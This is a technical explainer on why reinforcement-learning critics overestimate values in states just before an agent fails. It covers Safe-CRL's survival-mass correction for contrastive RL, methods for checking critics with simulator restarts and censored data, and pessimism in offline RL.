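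## Why does learning only from the steps before failure inflate values?

A program that learns only from steps the agent survived can overestimate the values of states before a fall, even if it records every fall correctly. This happens in *contrastive reinforcement learning*, a family of methods that teach an agent to reach goals without a hand-designed reward. The standard version neither takes a maximum over estimates nor bootstraps, so its overestimation has a different source from Q-learning's. *Arrive and Survive*, the study by Li and colleagues that defined survival mass, traces this overestimation to recordings that a failure cuts short.

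### Learning which states follow an action

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. The agent tries to reach a given goal, such as a position on the floor. The program records the states along the way, whether or not the agent succeeds.

For training, the program picks a state and action from a recording, then takes the state a random number of steps later. This later state is a *positive example* because it followed the action. States from other recordings serve as *negative examples*. A critic network learns to give positive examples high scores and negative ones low scores. With enough training, the score measures how much more common a state is after this action than in the data as a whole. A second network, the *actor*, learns to choose actions with high scores for the current goal.

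A jump is h steps long with probability (1 − γ) · γ^(h−1), so the average jump is 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, with this choice, the probability of landing on the goal is a Q-value, equal to the expected return of an agent that earns 1 − γ for every step at the goal. The value is 1 if the agent will be at the goal at every step from the next one onwards, and 0 if it will never be there. The critic learns from attempts at many goals, so it estimates this value for the agent's average behaviour, not for its pursuit of any one goal.

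The definitions assume that every trajectory goes on forever.

### Stretching a short future

This assumption does not hold for robots that can fall. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024) introduced a fast set of test tasks for these methods, and episodes with its four-legged "ant" or its humanoid can end early. Suppose the robot survives L more steps after the chosen action and then fails. With L = 10, about 90 per cent of random jumps would land beyond the failure, where there is no state to use. The program therefore jumps only to the ten steps that exist, and divides their probabilities by their sum, 1 − γ^L, so that they add up to 1.

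Li and colleagues work out what this does to the values. Let m be the discounted share of the future that one recording spends at the goal, with everything after the failure counting as time away from it. The true value is the average of m over the recordings that can follow the action. The critic instead learns

average of m / (1 − γ^L) ≥ average of m

The divisor is never more than 1, so the division cannot lower any term, and the learned value is never below the true one. The shorter the recording, the larger the amplification:

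| Survived steps before failure (L) | Amplification at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 10.5 |
| 50 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1.58 |
| 500 | 1.007 |

This can reverse the ranking of two actions. In the following calculated example, a lunge brings the agent to the goal on the second step but makes it fall after the tenth. A careful walk brings it to the goal on step 21, and it stays there permanently.

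| Action | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| Lunge and fall | 0.086 | 0.895 |
| Walk and stay | 0.818 | 0.818 |

The lunge is worth about a tenth as much as the walk, but the critic ranks it higher.

The inequality compares the learned value with the value of the recorded behaviour, but in a doomed state the learned value can exceed even the optimal value. If a fall is certain after ten more steps, no policy can spend more than ten steps at the goal, so no goal can have a value above 0.096. The learned value would still be 1 for an agent that spent all ten steps at the goal.

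The amplification factor applies to a recording, not a state, because nobody knows L until the failure happens. If an action is equally likely to lead to a fall after ten steps or to endless survival, the short recordings count 10.5 times as much as they should, while the long ones count correctly.

### What the rescaling removes

At every step it survives, the agent is in exactly one state. If each state counts as a separate goal, the true values of all goals therefore add up to the chance that the agent is still operating at a random future moment. This chance, called the survival mass, equals (1 − γ) times the value under a survival reward.

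After rescaling, the values of all goals add up to 1 for every state and action, however close the agent is to failure. Contrastive learning therefore captures where the agent goes while it survives but discards how long it survives, which is what a survival reward measures.

This result applies to contrastive learning. Standard Q-learning does no rescaling, so the inequality is not evidence that it overestimates values, although it can still do so for the other reasons already described.

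### Restoring the survival mass

Li and colleagues propose a method called Safe-CRL, which makes two corrections. The first weights each of the critic's training examples by 1 − γ^L, which cancels the division by the same number. An example from a recording with ten steps left then counts about a tenth as much as one from a very long recording.

The weights fix the balance between short and long recordings, but the learned values still add up to 1. The second correction therefore changes what the actor maximises:

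corrected score = critic's score + log Z

Here Z is the survival mass of the state and action. The critic's score is a logarithm, so adding log Z to it multiplies the value by Z. In the earlier example, the lunge has a survival mass of 0.096, so its value drops from 0.895 to the correct 0.086. The walk has a survival mass of 1 and keeps its value.

Another calculated example shows why the method needs both. An action is equally likely to lead to ten steps at goal A and then a fall, or to endless survival at goal B. The action's survival mass is 0.548.

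| Treatment | Value of goal A | Value of goal B |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.048 | 0.500 |
| No correction | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Critic's weights only | 0.087 | 0.913 |
| Actor's log Z only | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Both | 0.048 | 0.500 |

Using the critic's weights alone overvalues goal B, because the total has to stay at 1. The log Z term alone gets the total right but divides it wrongly between the goals. If all recordings that follow an action have the same length, the weights don't change the goals' relative values, and the log Z term is enough.

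A small separate network learns Z from the failure signal. For each training example, the program draws a random jump and labels it 1 if the agent was still operating at that moment and 0 if it had already failed. The average label is the survival mass. This method needs only a record of when failures happened, without bootstrapping or information about how dangerous a state is.

Episodes that reach their time limit complicate both corrections. The survival network counts a jump past the limit as survival, which is too optimistic for a robot that is already falling when time runs out. The critic's weights err in the other direction. They depend on the episode's recorded length, so a stable robot ten steps from the time limit gets the same low weight as one ten steps from a fall. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they do not correct for time limits.

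The result also requires the critic's scores to be comparable across actions. The training loss allows all scores for a given state and action to shift by an arbitrary constant, which could change the ranking of actions. Eysenbach and colleagues use a penalty to discourage this, and Safe-CRL keeps such a penalty, but it may not remove the constant completely in a real network.

Another solution would be to treat failure as a state that can follow an action, and let jumps past the end land there. That would preserve the missing probability. Li and colleagues decided against it because failure follows so many actions that it would need special treatment among the negative examples, and because it is not a goal anyone would give the agent.

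### Falling at the goal and getting stuck near failure

The inflated values can cause what Li and colleagues call *unsustainable goal reaching*, in which the agent reaches its goal but falls, crashes or overshoots immediately afterwards, as in the lunge example.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues had already reported that their humanoid "flings" itself at the goal and falls as soon as it arrives. They suspected that the agent was not optimising its objective effectively. The missing survival mass suggests instead that the agent optimises its objective well enough, but the objective leaves out most of what the agent loses by falling.

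Network size also matters. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) found that a humanoid controlled by a four-layer network fell or threw itself at the target, while one controlled by a 16-layer network walked upright. They trained both with the same contrastive method, so the method does not always produce lunging.

A method with a different objective can produce the same behaviour for another reason, so a humanoid falling at its goal is not enough to show that rescaling is the cause. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) describes humanoids that lunge and fall because their training minimises the time until they first reach the goal. That objective does not reward slowing down or staying. The remedy is to require several consecutive steps at the goal. Contrastive learning already counts time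 spent there, so this explanation does not directly apply to it.

The other pattern, *catastrophic failure bootstrapping*, keeps an agent from learning to survive in the first place. Here "bootstrapping" means a habit that reinforces itself, not the use of one estimate in the target for another. An untrained humanoid falls quickly, so almost all its early recordings are short. Each one still supplies positive examples at full strength, from which the actor learns that its actions lead reliably to the states just before the fall. The actor repeats those actions, so the new recordings are short too. An action that keeps the humanoid up for longer gets no credit for that alone, because its values also add up to 1.

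Rescaling does the most damage when the training data contain many falls, unlike the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues describe, which begins when falls become rare.

### Twelve tasks with falls and collisions

Li and colleagues compared Safe-CRL with the deep contrastive method of Wang and colleagues on twelve simulated tasks. In two, a simple robot or a car must reach a series of goals without entering an obstacle, a hazard or the area around a moving object. In the other ten, an ant or a humanoid must reach a fixed goal without falling over. Some of these ten take place in mazes, where touching a wall is allowed, and others contain pits, where falling in also ends the episode.

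To make falls more likely, the experiments used lower ground friction (0.6 instead of 1.0) and weaker humanoid motors for both methods. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, and γ was 0.99. The actor and critic each had 64 layers, except in the two navigation tasks, where each had eight. The results are averages over five training runs with different random seeds, each tested in 128 parallel copies of the task. The arrows point from the baseline to Safe-CRL.

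| Task | Steps at goal | Survived steps | Episodes that reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 1.94 → 1.98 | 555 → 632 | 81.6% → 83.0% |
| Car Goal | 2.17 → 2.39 | 465 → 550 | 74.2% → 79.7% |
| Ant Goal | 277 → 684 | 422 → 911 | 87.2% → 81.0% |
| Ant H-Maze | 391 → 413 | 587 → 796 | 58.3% → 54.0% |
| Ant Cross Maze | 216 → 314 | 426 → 785 | 56.1% → 46.0% |
| Ant Big Maze | 122 → 371 | 300 → 768 | 62.4% → 51.8% |
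| Ant Big Pitfall | 117 → 452 | 295 → 821 | 72.9% → 62.7% |
| Ant Hardest Pitfall | 109 → 348 | 491 → 847 | 41.8% → 51.3% |
| Humanoid Goal | 22 → 266 | 146 → 386 | 60.9% → 78.5% |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 0.6 → 200 | 130 → 374 | 5.6% → 31.9% |
| Humanoid Loop Pitfall | 14 → 493 | 121 → 638 | 53.7% → 68.0% |
| Humanoid Big Pitfall | 8 → 474 | 112 → 647 | 30.8% → 66.7% |

Average survival time rose in every task. Time at the goal barely changed in Point Goal and Ant H-Maze, where the differences were smaller than the spread between training runs. The gain in Car Goal was also small. In Point Goal and Car Goal, a new goal appears elsewhere as soon as the agent reaches the old one, so the agent cannot collect many steps at a goal. With these moving goals, Safe-CRL's advantage in survival time was 13.8 per cent in Point Goal and 18.3 per cent in Car Goal, compared with 5.0 and 2.2 per cent with fixed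 goals. This fits the theory, since an agent that still has goals to reach loses more by failing.

In five of the six ant tasks, fewer episodes reached the goal, although the agents spent more time there on average. In Ant Cross Maze, the share of episodes that reached the goal fell by ten percentage points. Li and colleagues also found uneven results across goal positions, even geometrically similar ones, and noted that their corrections do not improve exploration.

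The baseline results show signs of both failure patterns. In Ant Goal, the baseline reached the goal in more episodes than Safe-CRL did, but it stayed there for only about 317 steps per successful episode, compared with 844 for Safe-CRL. In Humanoid Goal, it stayed for about 36 steps, compared with 339. Such short stays would be expected if the agent reached the goal in a way it could not sustain. On the four humanoid tasks, the baseline's survival time also remained low throughout training, as it would if the agent were stuck near failure.

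Li and colleagues do not compare the baseline critic's values with the returns that followed, so neither observation shows directly that those values were inflated. The experiment's only evidence for the proposed mechanism is the effect of correcting it.

### Which correction did the work?

A smaller experiment tested the corrections separately, with three training runs per setting. The networks had 16 layers, except in Car Goal, where they had eight. Each cell gives the number of steps at the goal, followed by the number of steps survived.

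| Task | Baseline | Critic's weights only | Actor's log Z only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Goal | 2.2 / 465 | 2.2 / 471 | 2.4 / 537 | 2.4 / 556 |
| Humanoid Goal | 13.8 / 114 | 28.3 / 146 | 288.7 / 397 | 297.0 / 413 |
| Ant Big Maze | 89.7 / 261 | 91.4 / 292 | 337.0 / 694 | 352.9 / 726 |
| Ant Hardest Pitfall | 98.5 / 381 | 113.2 / 411 | 271.2 / 723 | 313.0 / 788 |

Almost all the improvement came from log Z, so the baseline's main problem was that its actor had no information about survival. The imbalance between short and long recordings mattered much less. The averages are slightly better with both corrections, but three runs are too few to draw firm conclusions from such small differences.

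According to the theory, log Z should have a coefficient of exactly 1. Li and colleagues also tried 0.2 and 5. A larger coefficient generally made the agents survive longer, but its effect on reaching goals varied between tasks. The experiments therefore support including survival in the actor's objective more clearly than they support a coefficient of exactly 1.

In the ten ant and humanoid tasks, Safe-CRL with eight layers did at least as well as the baseline with 64, so larger networks did not make the correction unnecessary. The survival network could stay small, since increasing it from four layers to 64 brought no consistent benefit. Its predictions rose and fell with the humanoids' actual survival times during training, which shows that it followed changes in the risk of failure, but the predictions could still have been too high throughout.

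Li and colleagues also replaced the survival network's random jumps with bootstrapping, which brings the method closer to Q-learning under a survival reward. They took the lower of two critics' estimates, a common protection against overestimation. Performance dropped substantially in Car Goal and Humanoid Goal but remained competitive in the ant tasks they tested. They do not report whether the bootstrapped estimates were too high or too low, so either error could have caused the drop.

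## How can one tell that a value near failure is too high?

A direct check for overestimation compares the critic's estimate for a state with the returns that actually follow from that state. The experiments with Safe-CRL lack this check. An experimenter can do it in a simulator by restarting from the same state as often as necessary. With recorded episodes alone, the comparison is easy to get wrong, especially near failure.

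### Restarting from a saved state

During training, the experimenter saves a sample of states and a copy of the network. To test a Q-value, they restore a state, take the action and then follow a fixed policy until the agent fails, adding up the discounted rewards. The average over many runs approaches the action's value under that policy. If the estimate is meant to describe the greedy policy, the runs must not include exploration.

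Restoring a CartPole state means setting four numbers, but restoring a state in a robot simulator takes more care. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) points out that overwriting the observations in MuJoCo does not change the underlying state, so the experimenter has to set the positions and velocities directly. The experimenter also has to guess any hidden variables that nobody recorded. *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States* (2025) warns that one way of choosing between such guesses can fail with the most natural restart procedure.

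The step counter must also restart. If a safe CartPole state saved at step 480 keeps its old counter, the run stops after 20 steps and the state appears to be worth 18.2 instead of 100. The runs can still be finite, because at γ = 0.99 all the rewards after the first 459 steps add less than one point.

An estimate above the greedy policy's average return is too high for that policy, but a better policy might still achieve it. In CartPole, the experimenter can check this for states very close to a fall by trying every sequence of ten pushes. Each push has two possible directions, so there are only 1,024 sequences. If they all end in a fall, the longest one gives the exact optimal value. For example, if it contains seven survived steps, the optimal value is 6.8, and any higher estimate is too high for every policy.

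### How many runs are enough?

CartPole's simulation has no randomness, so a single run of the greedy policy gives that policy's exact value. When there is randomness, returns near failure can vary greatly, because one run may end at once and the next may never end. The table shows roughly how many runs are needed for a 95 per cent margin of error of 5 points or 1 point. In the first three rows, the agent either recovers for good or falls immediately.

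| Situation | True value | Standard deviation of one return | Runs for ±5 | Runs for ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of rescue | 1 | 9.9 | 15 | 380 |
| 10% chance of rescue | 10 | 30 | 140 | 3,500 |
| 50% chance of rescue | 50 | 50 | 380 | 9,600 |
| 1% risk of failure on every step | 49.7 | 29 | 130 | 3,200 |

A smoothing error of 90 points therefore shows up after a handful of runs, while a maximisation bias of 7 or 14 points can take hundreds of runs to detect. The usual formula behind the table is unreliable when rescues are rare. With a 1 per cent chance of rescue, 15 runs contain no rescue 86 per cent of the time. Even after 100 failed runs, the chance of rescue could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent, which would rule out an estimate of 20 but not an estimate of 2.

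The restart test in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* starts with 128 continuations from each saved point. It adds batches of 64 until the 95 per cent interval for the success rate extends no more than 4 percentage points to either side, or the total reaches 256. For a state with an even chance of success, 256 runs still leave a margin of about 6 points. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) used 2,048 runs for each of 256 state-action pairs, more than half a million in total. For a success rate, 2,048 runs per pair would give a margin of about 2 points even in the worst case.

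It drew those pairs at random from the replay buffer, which is a poor way to find near-failure states. If one stored state in a thousand is close to failure, a random sample of 256 will contain none of them 77 per cent of the time. A better sample would deliberately include states from the last stretch before each fall. Choosing states this way does not bias the test as long as the experimenter counts only the outcomes of new runs, not the original fall.

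An experimenter who uses one set of runs to sort states by risk needs a separate set to check their values. Suppose rescue is worth 100 and many states each have an even chance of it. If the experimenter runs each state four times, about one state in 16 will show no rescues, and a correct estimate of 50 for that state will look 50 points too high. A second set of runs from the states that showed no rescues would average about 50, which would show that their estimates were correct.

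### Sorting states by what happened next

Counting backwards from failures makes even perfect estimates look too high near failure. Researchers often use this method when they can't restart the simulator. They collect all the states a fixed number of steps before a fall, such as ten or fifty, and compare the average estimate with the average return that followed.

Suppose every step carries a 1 per cent risk of failure, whatever the agent does. All states are then equally dangerous, and their value v satisfies v = 0.99 × (1 + 0.99v), which gives 49.7. A perfect critic estimates 49.7 everywhere. Counting backwards from the failures produces this comparison:

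| Survived steps before the failure | Observed return | Apparent error of the correct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +49.7 |
| 10 | 9.6 | +40.2 |
| 50 | 39.5 | +10.2 |
| 100 | 63.4 | −13.6 |
| 500 | 99.3 | −49.6 |

No danger was approaching, although the estimates make it look as if the critic missed some. As with the steps before a fall on the narrow beam, the error comes from the sorting, so more data would not help. A real critic that misses danger would produce a similar pattern, so the flat estimates before collisions in *ReBound* are hard to interpret.

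A fair comparison groups states by something that could be known before the outcome, such as the pole's angle or the estimate itself. For example, one can collect all states with estimates between 40 and 60 and check whether their returns average about 50. In the 1 per cent example, every estimate is 49.7 and the returns average 49.7, so this check finds no overestimation.

This check works with ordinary recordings if they come from the policy that the estimates describe. But states from the same episode end in the same fall, so a thousand states from ten episodes provide only ten independent outcomes. A group's average can also be correct even though the critic overvalues half the states in the group and undervalues the rest.

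### Runs that stop before the agent fails

Statisticians call an observation *censored* if it stops before the event of interest. An episode that reaches its time limit shows that the agent survived at least that long, but not how much longer it would have lasted. Consider a state 50 steps before the limit, again with a 1 per cent risk on every step. The agent is still running at the limit in 60.5 per cent of episodes, and the calculated average return depends heavily on how the experimenter treats those episodes:

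| Treatment of runs that reach the limit | Average return |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 19.3 |
| Count only the rewards before the limit | 31.5 |
| Assume the agent would never have failed | 68.1 |
| Correct value | 49.7 |

The first two treatments make a correct estimate look too high, and the third, which Li and colleagues' survival network uses, makes it look too low. Without further assumptions, the data show only that the value lies between 31.5 and 68.1. If a simulator is available, the simplest solution is to let the run continue.

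When patients leave a trial alive, medical researchers can't observe their full survival times. *Q-Learning with Censored Data* (Goldberg and Kosorok, 2012) adapts Q-learning to choose a series of cancer treatments, with survival time as the reward. The method works backwards from the last treatment stage. It leaves out stages that were cut short and weights each complete stage by one divided by the probability that a patient would still have been under observation when it ended. If half of all patients would have left the trial by month 12, a complete stage that ends in that month counts double.

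Goldberg and Kosorok tested the method on a simulated three-year trial with two treatments and up to three stages. Ignoring the censoring made only a moderate difference when patients' departure times were spread evenly. It caused a substantial bias when half of the patients departed on average and their departure times followed an exponential distribution, which left fewer long survival times in the data.

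The weights are valid only if patients leave for reasons unrelated to their health. They also can't recover information about survival after the trial ends, so the method maximises survival up to that point. CartPole's limit stops every surviving run at the same step, so there are no runs past that step to reweight. The method would suit robot recordings that stop at random times.

Episode scores are also hard to compare with values because they usually add up rewards without discounting. In the 1 per cent example, the agent survives 99 steps on average, so its average score is 99, while its correct value is 49.7. Putting the average of 99 steps into the formula for V(k) gives 63.0, which is still too high, because discounting reduces long runs more than short ones. The experimenter has to discount each run separately and then take the average.

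### Using fatal steps to calibrate a critic

One can check a critic without restarts by looking at steps that end in failure. When the critic's estimate is compared with a one-step target, an error in the estimate for either the current state or the next one can affect the comparison. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that the second error enters only if the episode continues. With a survival reward, the target for a fatal step is exactly 0, so if an action is certain to fail at once, any positive estimate for it is too high by that amount.

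Cicek, Duran and colleagues (2021), in *AWD3*, built a training method on this idea. It extends TD3, a widely used algorithm that builds its targets from the lower of two critics' estimates, which can make values too low. A later variant, WD3, mixes the lower estimate with the average of the two:

combined estimate = β · lower + (1 − β) · average

WD3 keeps β fixed. AWD3 adjusts it after each failure:

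β ← β − μ · (r − combined estimate for the fatal step)

r is the reward on the fatal step, and μ is 0.0001. Episodes that reach a time limit do not count as failures. If the estimate is higher than the reward, β rises and later targets are lower. β can range from 0 to 2.5, and above 1 the combined estimate is lower than either critic's. If the critics' estimates are 20 and 30, the combined estimate is 25 at β = 0, 20 at β = 1 and 12.5 at β = 2.5.

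The table shows the highest average returns over five training runs of one million steps:

| Task | TD3 | WD3 | AWD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,926 | 4,157 | 4,948 |
| Hopper | 3,364 | 3,329 | 3,373 |
| Walker2d | 3,640 | 4,217 | 4,390 |
| Bipedal Walker | 308.0 | 308.7 | 309.5 |
| Humanoid | 5,286 | 5,219 | 5,228 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 9,359.7 | 9,359.8 | 9,359.8 |
| Lunar Lander | 288.7 | 290.2 | 293.6 |

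AWD3 had or tied for the highest score on six of the seven tasks, but most of the differences are small compared with the spread between runs. Every 50,000 steps, Cicek and colleagues also compared value estimates with simulated returns for 1,000 state-action pairs chosen at random from the replay buffer. AWD3's estimates were the closest to the simulated returns. On Walker2d, TD3's estimates were too low at first and too high by the end, so a fixed amount of caution would not have suited the whole of training.

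The calibration uses a single β for every state, so correcting an overestimate on fatal steps also lowers the targets for safe ones. β acts only through the gap between the two critics, which learn from the same data. If both overestimate a fatal action by the same amount because they smooth over the same drop in value, changing β has no effect.

AWD3 also repeats the sorting mistake when failure depends on chance. With a 1 per cent risk on every step, the correct estimate for an action is 49.7, even if that action ends in failure. AWD3 would compare this estimate with a reward of 0 and raise β by about 0.005. Starting from 1.25, the middle of its range, β would reach its maximum after about 250 such failures, even though the critics' estimates were correct. The comparison is valid only when the recorded state and action made failure certain.

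### Errors averaged over all states

Published tests of overestimation usually average over all the states the agent visits. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN's estimates, averaged over test phases of 125,000 steps, with the discounted returns the trained agents collected. They found overestimation in all 49 Atari games tested, but these averages don't show whether the error was larger just before a lost life.

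The average error over all states can be negative even when the critic overvalues the states near failure. Suppose 99 per cent of the states are safe and the critic undervalues them by 1 point, while the other 1 per cent are doomed and it overvalues them by 90. The average error is −0.09, so the critic appears almost perfectly accurate, with a slight tendency to undervalue states.

Measuring how often a critic overestimates has the same weakness, since the frequency in this example would be only 1 per cent. *A Geometric Approach to Soft Actor-Critic with Zonotopes for Locomotion Learning* (2026) reports both the frequency of overestimation and the average size of the error for a new algorithm on four simulated tasks. The algorithm almost never overestimated, yet on three of the tasks its estimates were further from the returns than those of any other algorithm in the comparison. On one of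 those three, Ant, it also earned the highest return. The paper points out that an error shared by all actions does not change which actions the agent prefers.

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* splits the critic's mean squared error into two parts. One measures whether the critic's average over an episode is correct, and the other measures whether its estimates rise and fall in the right places. The second part is more informative for survival tasks, because a critic can have the right average and still miss the drop in value before failure.

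A limited search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that break down value errors by a state's true distance from failure or its true risk. A few come close. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* gives errors at 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the way through an attempt, but this measures progress rather than danger. Kumar and colleagues tested their auction critic close to the end of a series, but only in one state.

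The nearest candidate is another test in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, on a grid called FrozenLake, where falling into a hole ends the episode. The true value of each square is the probability of reaching the goal from there, so the error next to a hole can be measured exactly. The paper maps the true and learned values and finds that the learned ones become smoother and less accurate as the grid grows. But its error figures summarise the whole grid and do not report the squares beside the holes separately.

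## How does the error change what the agent does?

A greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so an error changes its behaviour only if it changes which action ranks first. If every estimate in a state is 50 points too high, the agent acts as it would with correct values. If only the estimate for a dangerous action is too high, the agent takes that action when the error is larger than the difference in true value between it and the best action.

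### When inflation reverses a choice

Under a pure survival reward, the highest correct value is 100, which is the value of a truly safe action. Suppose an agent can either stay safe or enter the state from the earlier two-action example, where both actions give an even chance of survival. Entering is worth 50.5, but after four tries of each action, the agent's estimate of that value averages about 64. The error narrows the gap between the two choices from about 50 points to 36, but staying safe still ranks first.

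Suppose the agent can choose, once per episode, to enter the risky state for a bonus of 40. The true value of entering is 1 + 40 + 0.99 × 50 = 90.5, so the agent should still stay safe. With the inflated estimate of 63.7 for the risky state, entering appears to be worth 104. The agent therefore enters, scores 9.5 points less on average than if it had stayed safe, and falls half the time.

The figure of 63.7 is an average over many agents. An individual agent prefers to enter only if it has survived at least three of its four tries with one of the actions, which happens in 53 per cent of cases. With correct values, the bonus would have to exceed 49.5 to justify the risk, but at the average estimate a bonus of 36 is enough. The error therefore matters most when a reward for something else, such as speed or reaching a goal, almost compensates for the danger.

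A bonus isn't necessary if the agent has no truly safe option. With the earlier alternative worth 60, the same 53 per cent of agents would enter.

The size of the gap also matters when an agent chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimates. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) uses a common rule of this kind, which multiplies an action's previous probability by exp(Q/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The *temperature* β sets how strongly the agent favours high estimates. The table applies the rule to the two pushes in the last recoverable state of the pole example, with equal previous probabilities and β = 10. It includes the correct gap and the three gaps that smoothing produced with different mixes of training data.

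| Gap between the two pushes | Probability of the wrong push |
|---|---|
| 90 (correct) | 0.01% |
| 37 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 1 | 48% |

The correct push ranks first in every row, but in the last row the agent chooses almost at random. The effect may be weaker in practice, because Milosevic and colleagues' algorithm adjusts β to control how much the policy changes at each update.

### Errors that the agent corrects by falling

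An agent that acts on an overestimate gathers evidence that helps correct it. Suppose it has survived three of four tries with one risky action and two of four with the other, so their averages are 75 and 50. With the bonus, entering seems worth 41 + 0.99 × 75 = 115. If the agent enters, takes the first action and falls, that action's average drops to 60 and entering seems worth 100.4. After another fall, the average is 50, entering seems worth 90.5, and the agent stays safe. A lucky survival would delay the correction, but repeated tries pull the average towards its true value of 50.

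Underestimates can last longer. With a bonus of 60, entering would be worth 110.5 and the agent should take the risk. If both of its averages happen to be 25, entering appears worth only 86. The agent then stays away and, unless it explores, never learns it was wrong.

Lee's analysis of Q-learning, where the bound on overestimates shrinks more slowly, suggests the reverse. But in Lee's worked example, the overestimated action gets only a tenth of the updates. A greedy agent would choose that action most of the time and so correct it sooner.

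Sutton and Barto's example in *Q-learning*, in which a route with a negative average reward appears to have a positive one, also shows how the error changes an agent's choices. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to a state where every action gives a random reward with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1.

Over 10,000 runs, Q-learning at first went left much more often than right. More experience reduced the error, but even after its behaviour settled, the agent went left about 5 per cent more often than was optimal. The learning rate was fixed at 0.1, so the noise never averaged out. Double Q-learning was almost unaffected, which is good evidence that maximisation bias caused the difference. The task has no survival reward, but like the bonus example, it offers a choice between a certain option and a noisy one that is slightly worse.

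The agent has to fail in order to correct its overestimates, which matters little in a simulator but can be expensive on a real robot. If the agent uses a neural network, it may also forget the correction, as in the cycle that Lipton and colleagues describe.

### Learning from fixed records

In *offline reinforcement learning*, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try actions itself. If the recordings show four tries of an action and three end in survival, the estimate stays at 75 however long training lasts. An agent trained this way first takes the risk when it is deployed.

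The problem is worse for actions that never appear in the recordings, because the network has to extrapolate their values. Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) encountered this in *IntelliLung*, where they trained programs to recommend ventilator settings in intensive care. Their data covered 12,572 patients and about 1.25 million hours of ventilation. Six settings, divided into ranges, gave 26,880 possible combinations, but only 1,870 occurred in the data. Some of the missing combinations would be dangerous, such as too little air together with too little oxygen.

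Yousuf and colleagues warn that a learner may overestimate the value of unseen combinations and choose them even with the usual safeguards, so they removed all of them from the list of possible actions. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a combination that doctors used for one patient may be untested, or harmful, for a patient in a different condition.

Evaluating an offline policy also usually means learning more values from the same data. Yousuf and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate how well each policy would do, and measured how closely its choices matched the recorded ones.

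| Policy | Match with recorded treatment (higher is closer) | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| HybridEDAC | −38.13 | −3.02 |
| FactoredCQL | −28.53 | −5.42 |
| HybridIQL | −0.38 | −6.90 |
| Clinicians | – | −8.83 |

The policy with the best estimated value is also the one furthest from what the doctors did. It may be better, or the evaluation may overestimate it because the data contain little evidence about its choices. Yousuf and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation can overestimate values in such cases, and suggest that clinicians would be more likely to adopt HybridIQL, which stays close to existing practice. The scores don't measure the size of any overestimate, since nobody treated patients with these policies.

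### How pessimism produces a survival instinct

Most offline methods protect against overestimation with *pessimism*, which lowers the value of actions that lead outside the recorded data. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning and Implicit Human Bias in Data*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that pessimism can keep an agent from failing even when its reward is meaningless, an effect they call a *survival instinct*.

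In one test, researchers trained agents on recordings of the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward as fast as possible without falling. They replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true rewards. These agents often scored higher than the policy that had produced the recordings, and some scored higher than agents trained on the true reward. The agents trained on the replacement rewards also kept the hopper upright for longer.

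Suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, so that no value can be below −100. Every recorded reward is zero, and the learner assigns the lowest possible value, −100, wherever a recording stops. A state k steps before the end of its recording is then worth −100 × 0.99^k. This is −90.4 with ten steps left, and 0 if the agent can stay within the data forever. A penalty of 100 for failure would give the same values, so the pessimistic assumption in effect adds a reward for survival.

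The random rewards average 0.5 per step, so they could encourage survival without any pessimism. This doesn't apply to the zero or negated rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues also removed the steps that ended in failure before training the hopper on wrong rewards, so the agents had no direct record that falling ends an episode.

A grid task illustrates the mechanism. The agent should reach a key without touching lava. Recordings stopped early if the agent touched the lava and otherwise continued to the time limit. A tabular method started from very low values and subtracted a larger penalty for rarely recorded actions. It treated recordings that stopped early as having the lowest return. It solved the task with each of the wrong rewards, while an agent that only imitated the recordings failed.

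Staying within the recorded data helps only if long survival in that data is a sign of good behaviour. In most of the hopper data, longer recordings had higher scores because poor attempts ended in falls. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the full version of the study, gives conditions on the data under which an offline learner finds a safe and nearly optimal policy from any reward in a given class.

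The same study trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, and many of the agents did not benefit. In another task, the half-cheetah, all recordings lasted 1,000 steps, so length did not indicate quality. Agents trained on that task with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded behaviour. Wrong rewards also generally gave worse results than true ones on hopper and walker recordings from many different policies. These recordings contained many ways to survive without doing the task well. CQL, a popular algorithm, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on all the walker data.

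The survival instinct comes from values that are deliberately too low outside the data. This error works as an incentive because it changes which actions rank first. Li, Misra and colleagues measured scores and episode lengths rather than value estimates, so their experiments don't show how large the errors were. Pessimism about missing data also doesn't guarantee a correct value for a near-failure state that appears often in the data.

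### Falling with correct values

An agent can also fall repeatedly when its estimates are exactly right, because Q-learning's values leave out the random moves of exploration.

Suppose an agent moves along the edge of a platform and collects a survival reward. It has four possible moves, one of which takes it over the edge, and it chooses at random on one step in ten. It therefore steps off with a probability of 2.5 per cent on each step. Q-learning correctly values the edge at 100, because the best policy never steps off. If the exploring agent stays at the edge, its actual value v satisfies

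v = 0.975 × (1 + 0.99v)

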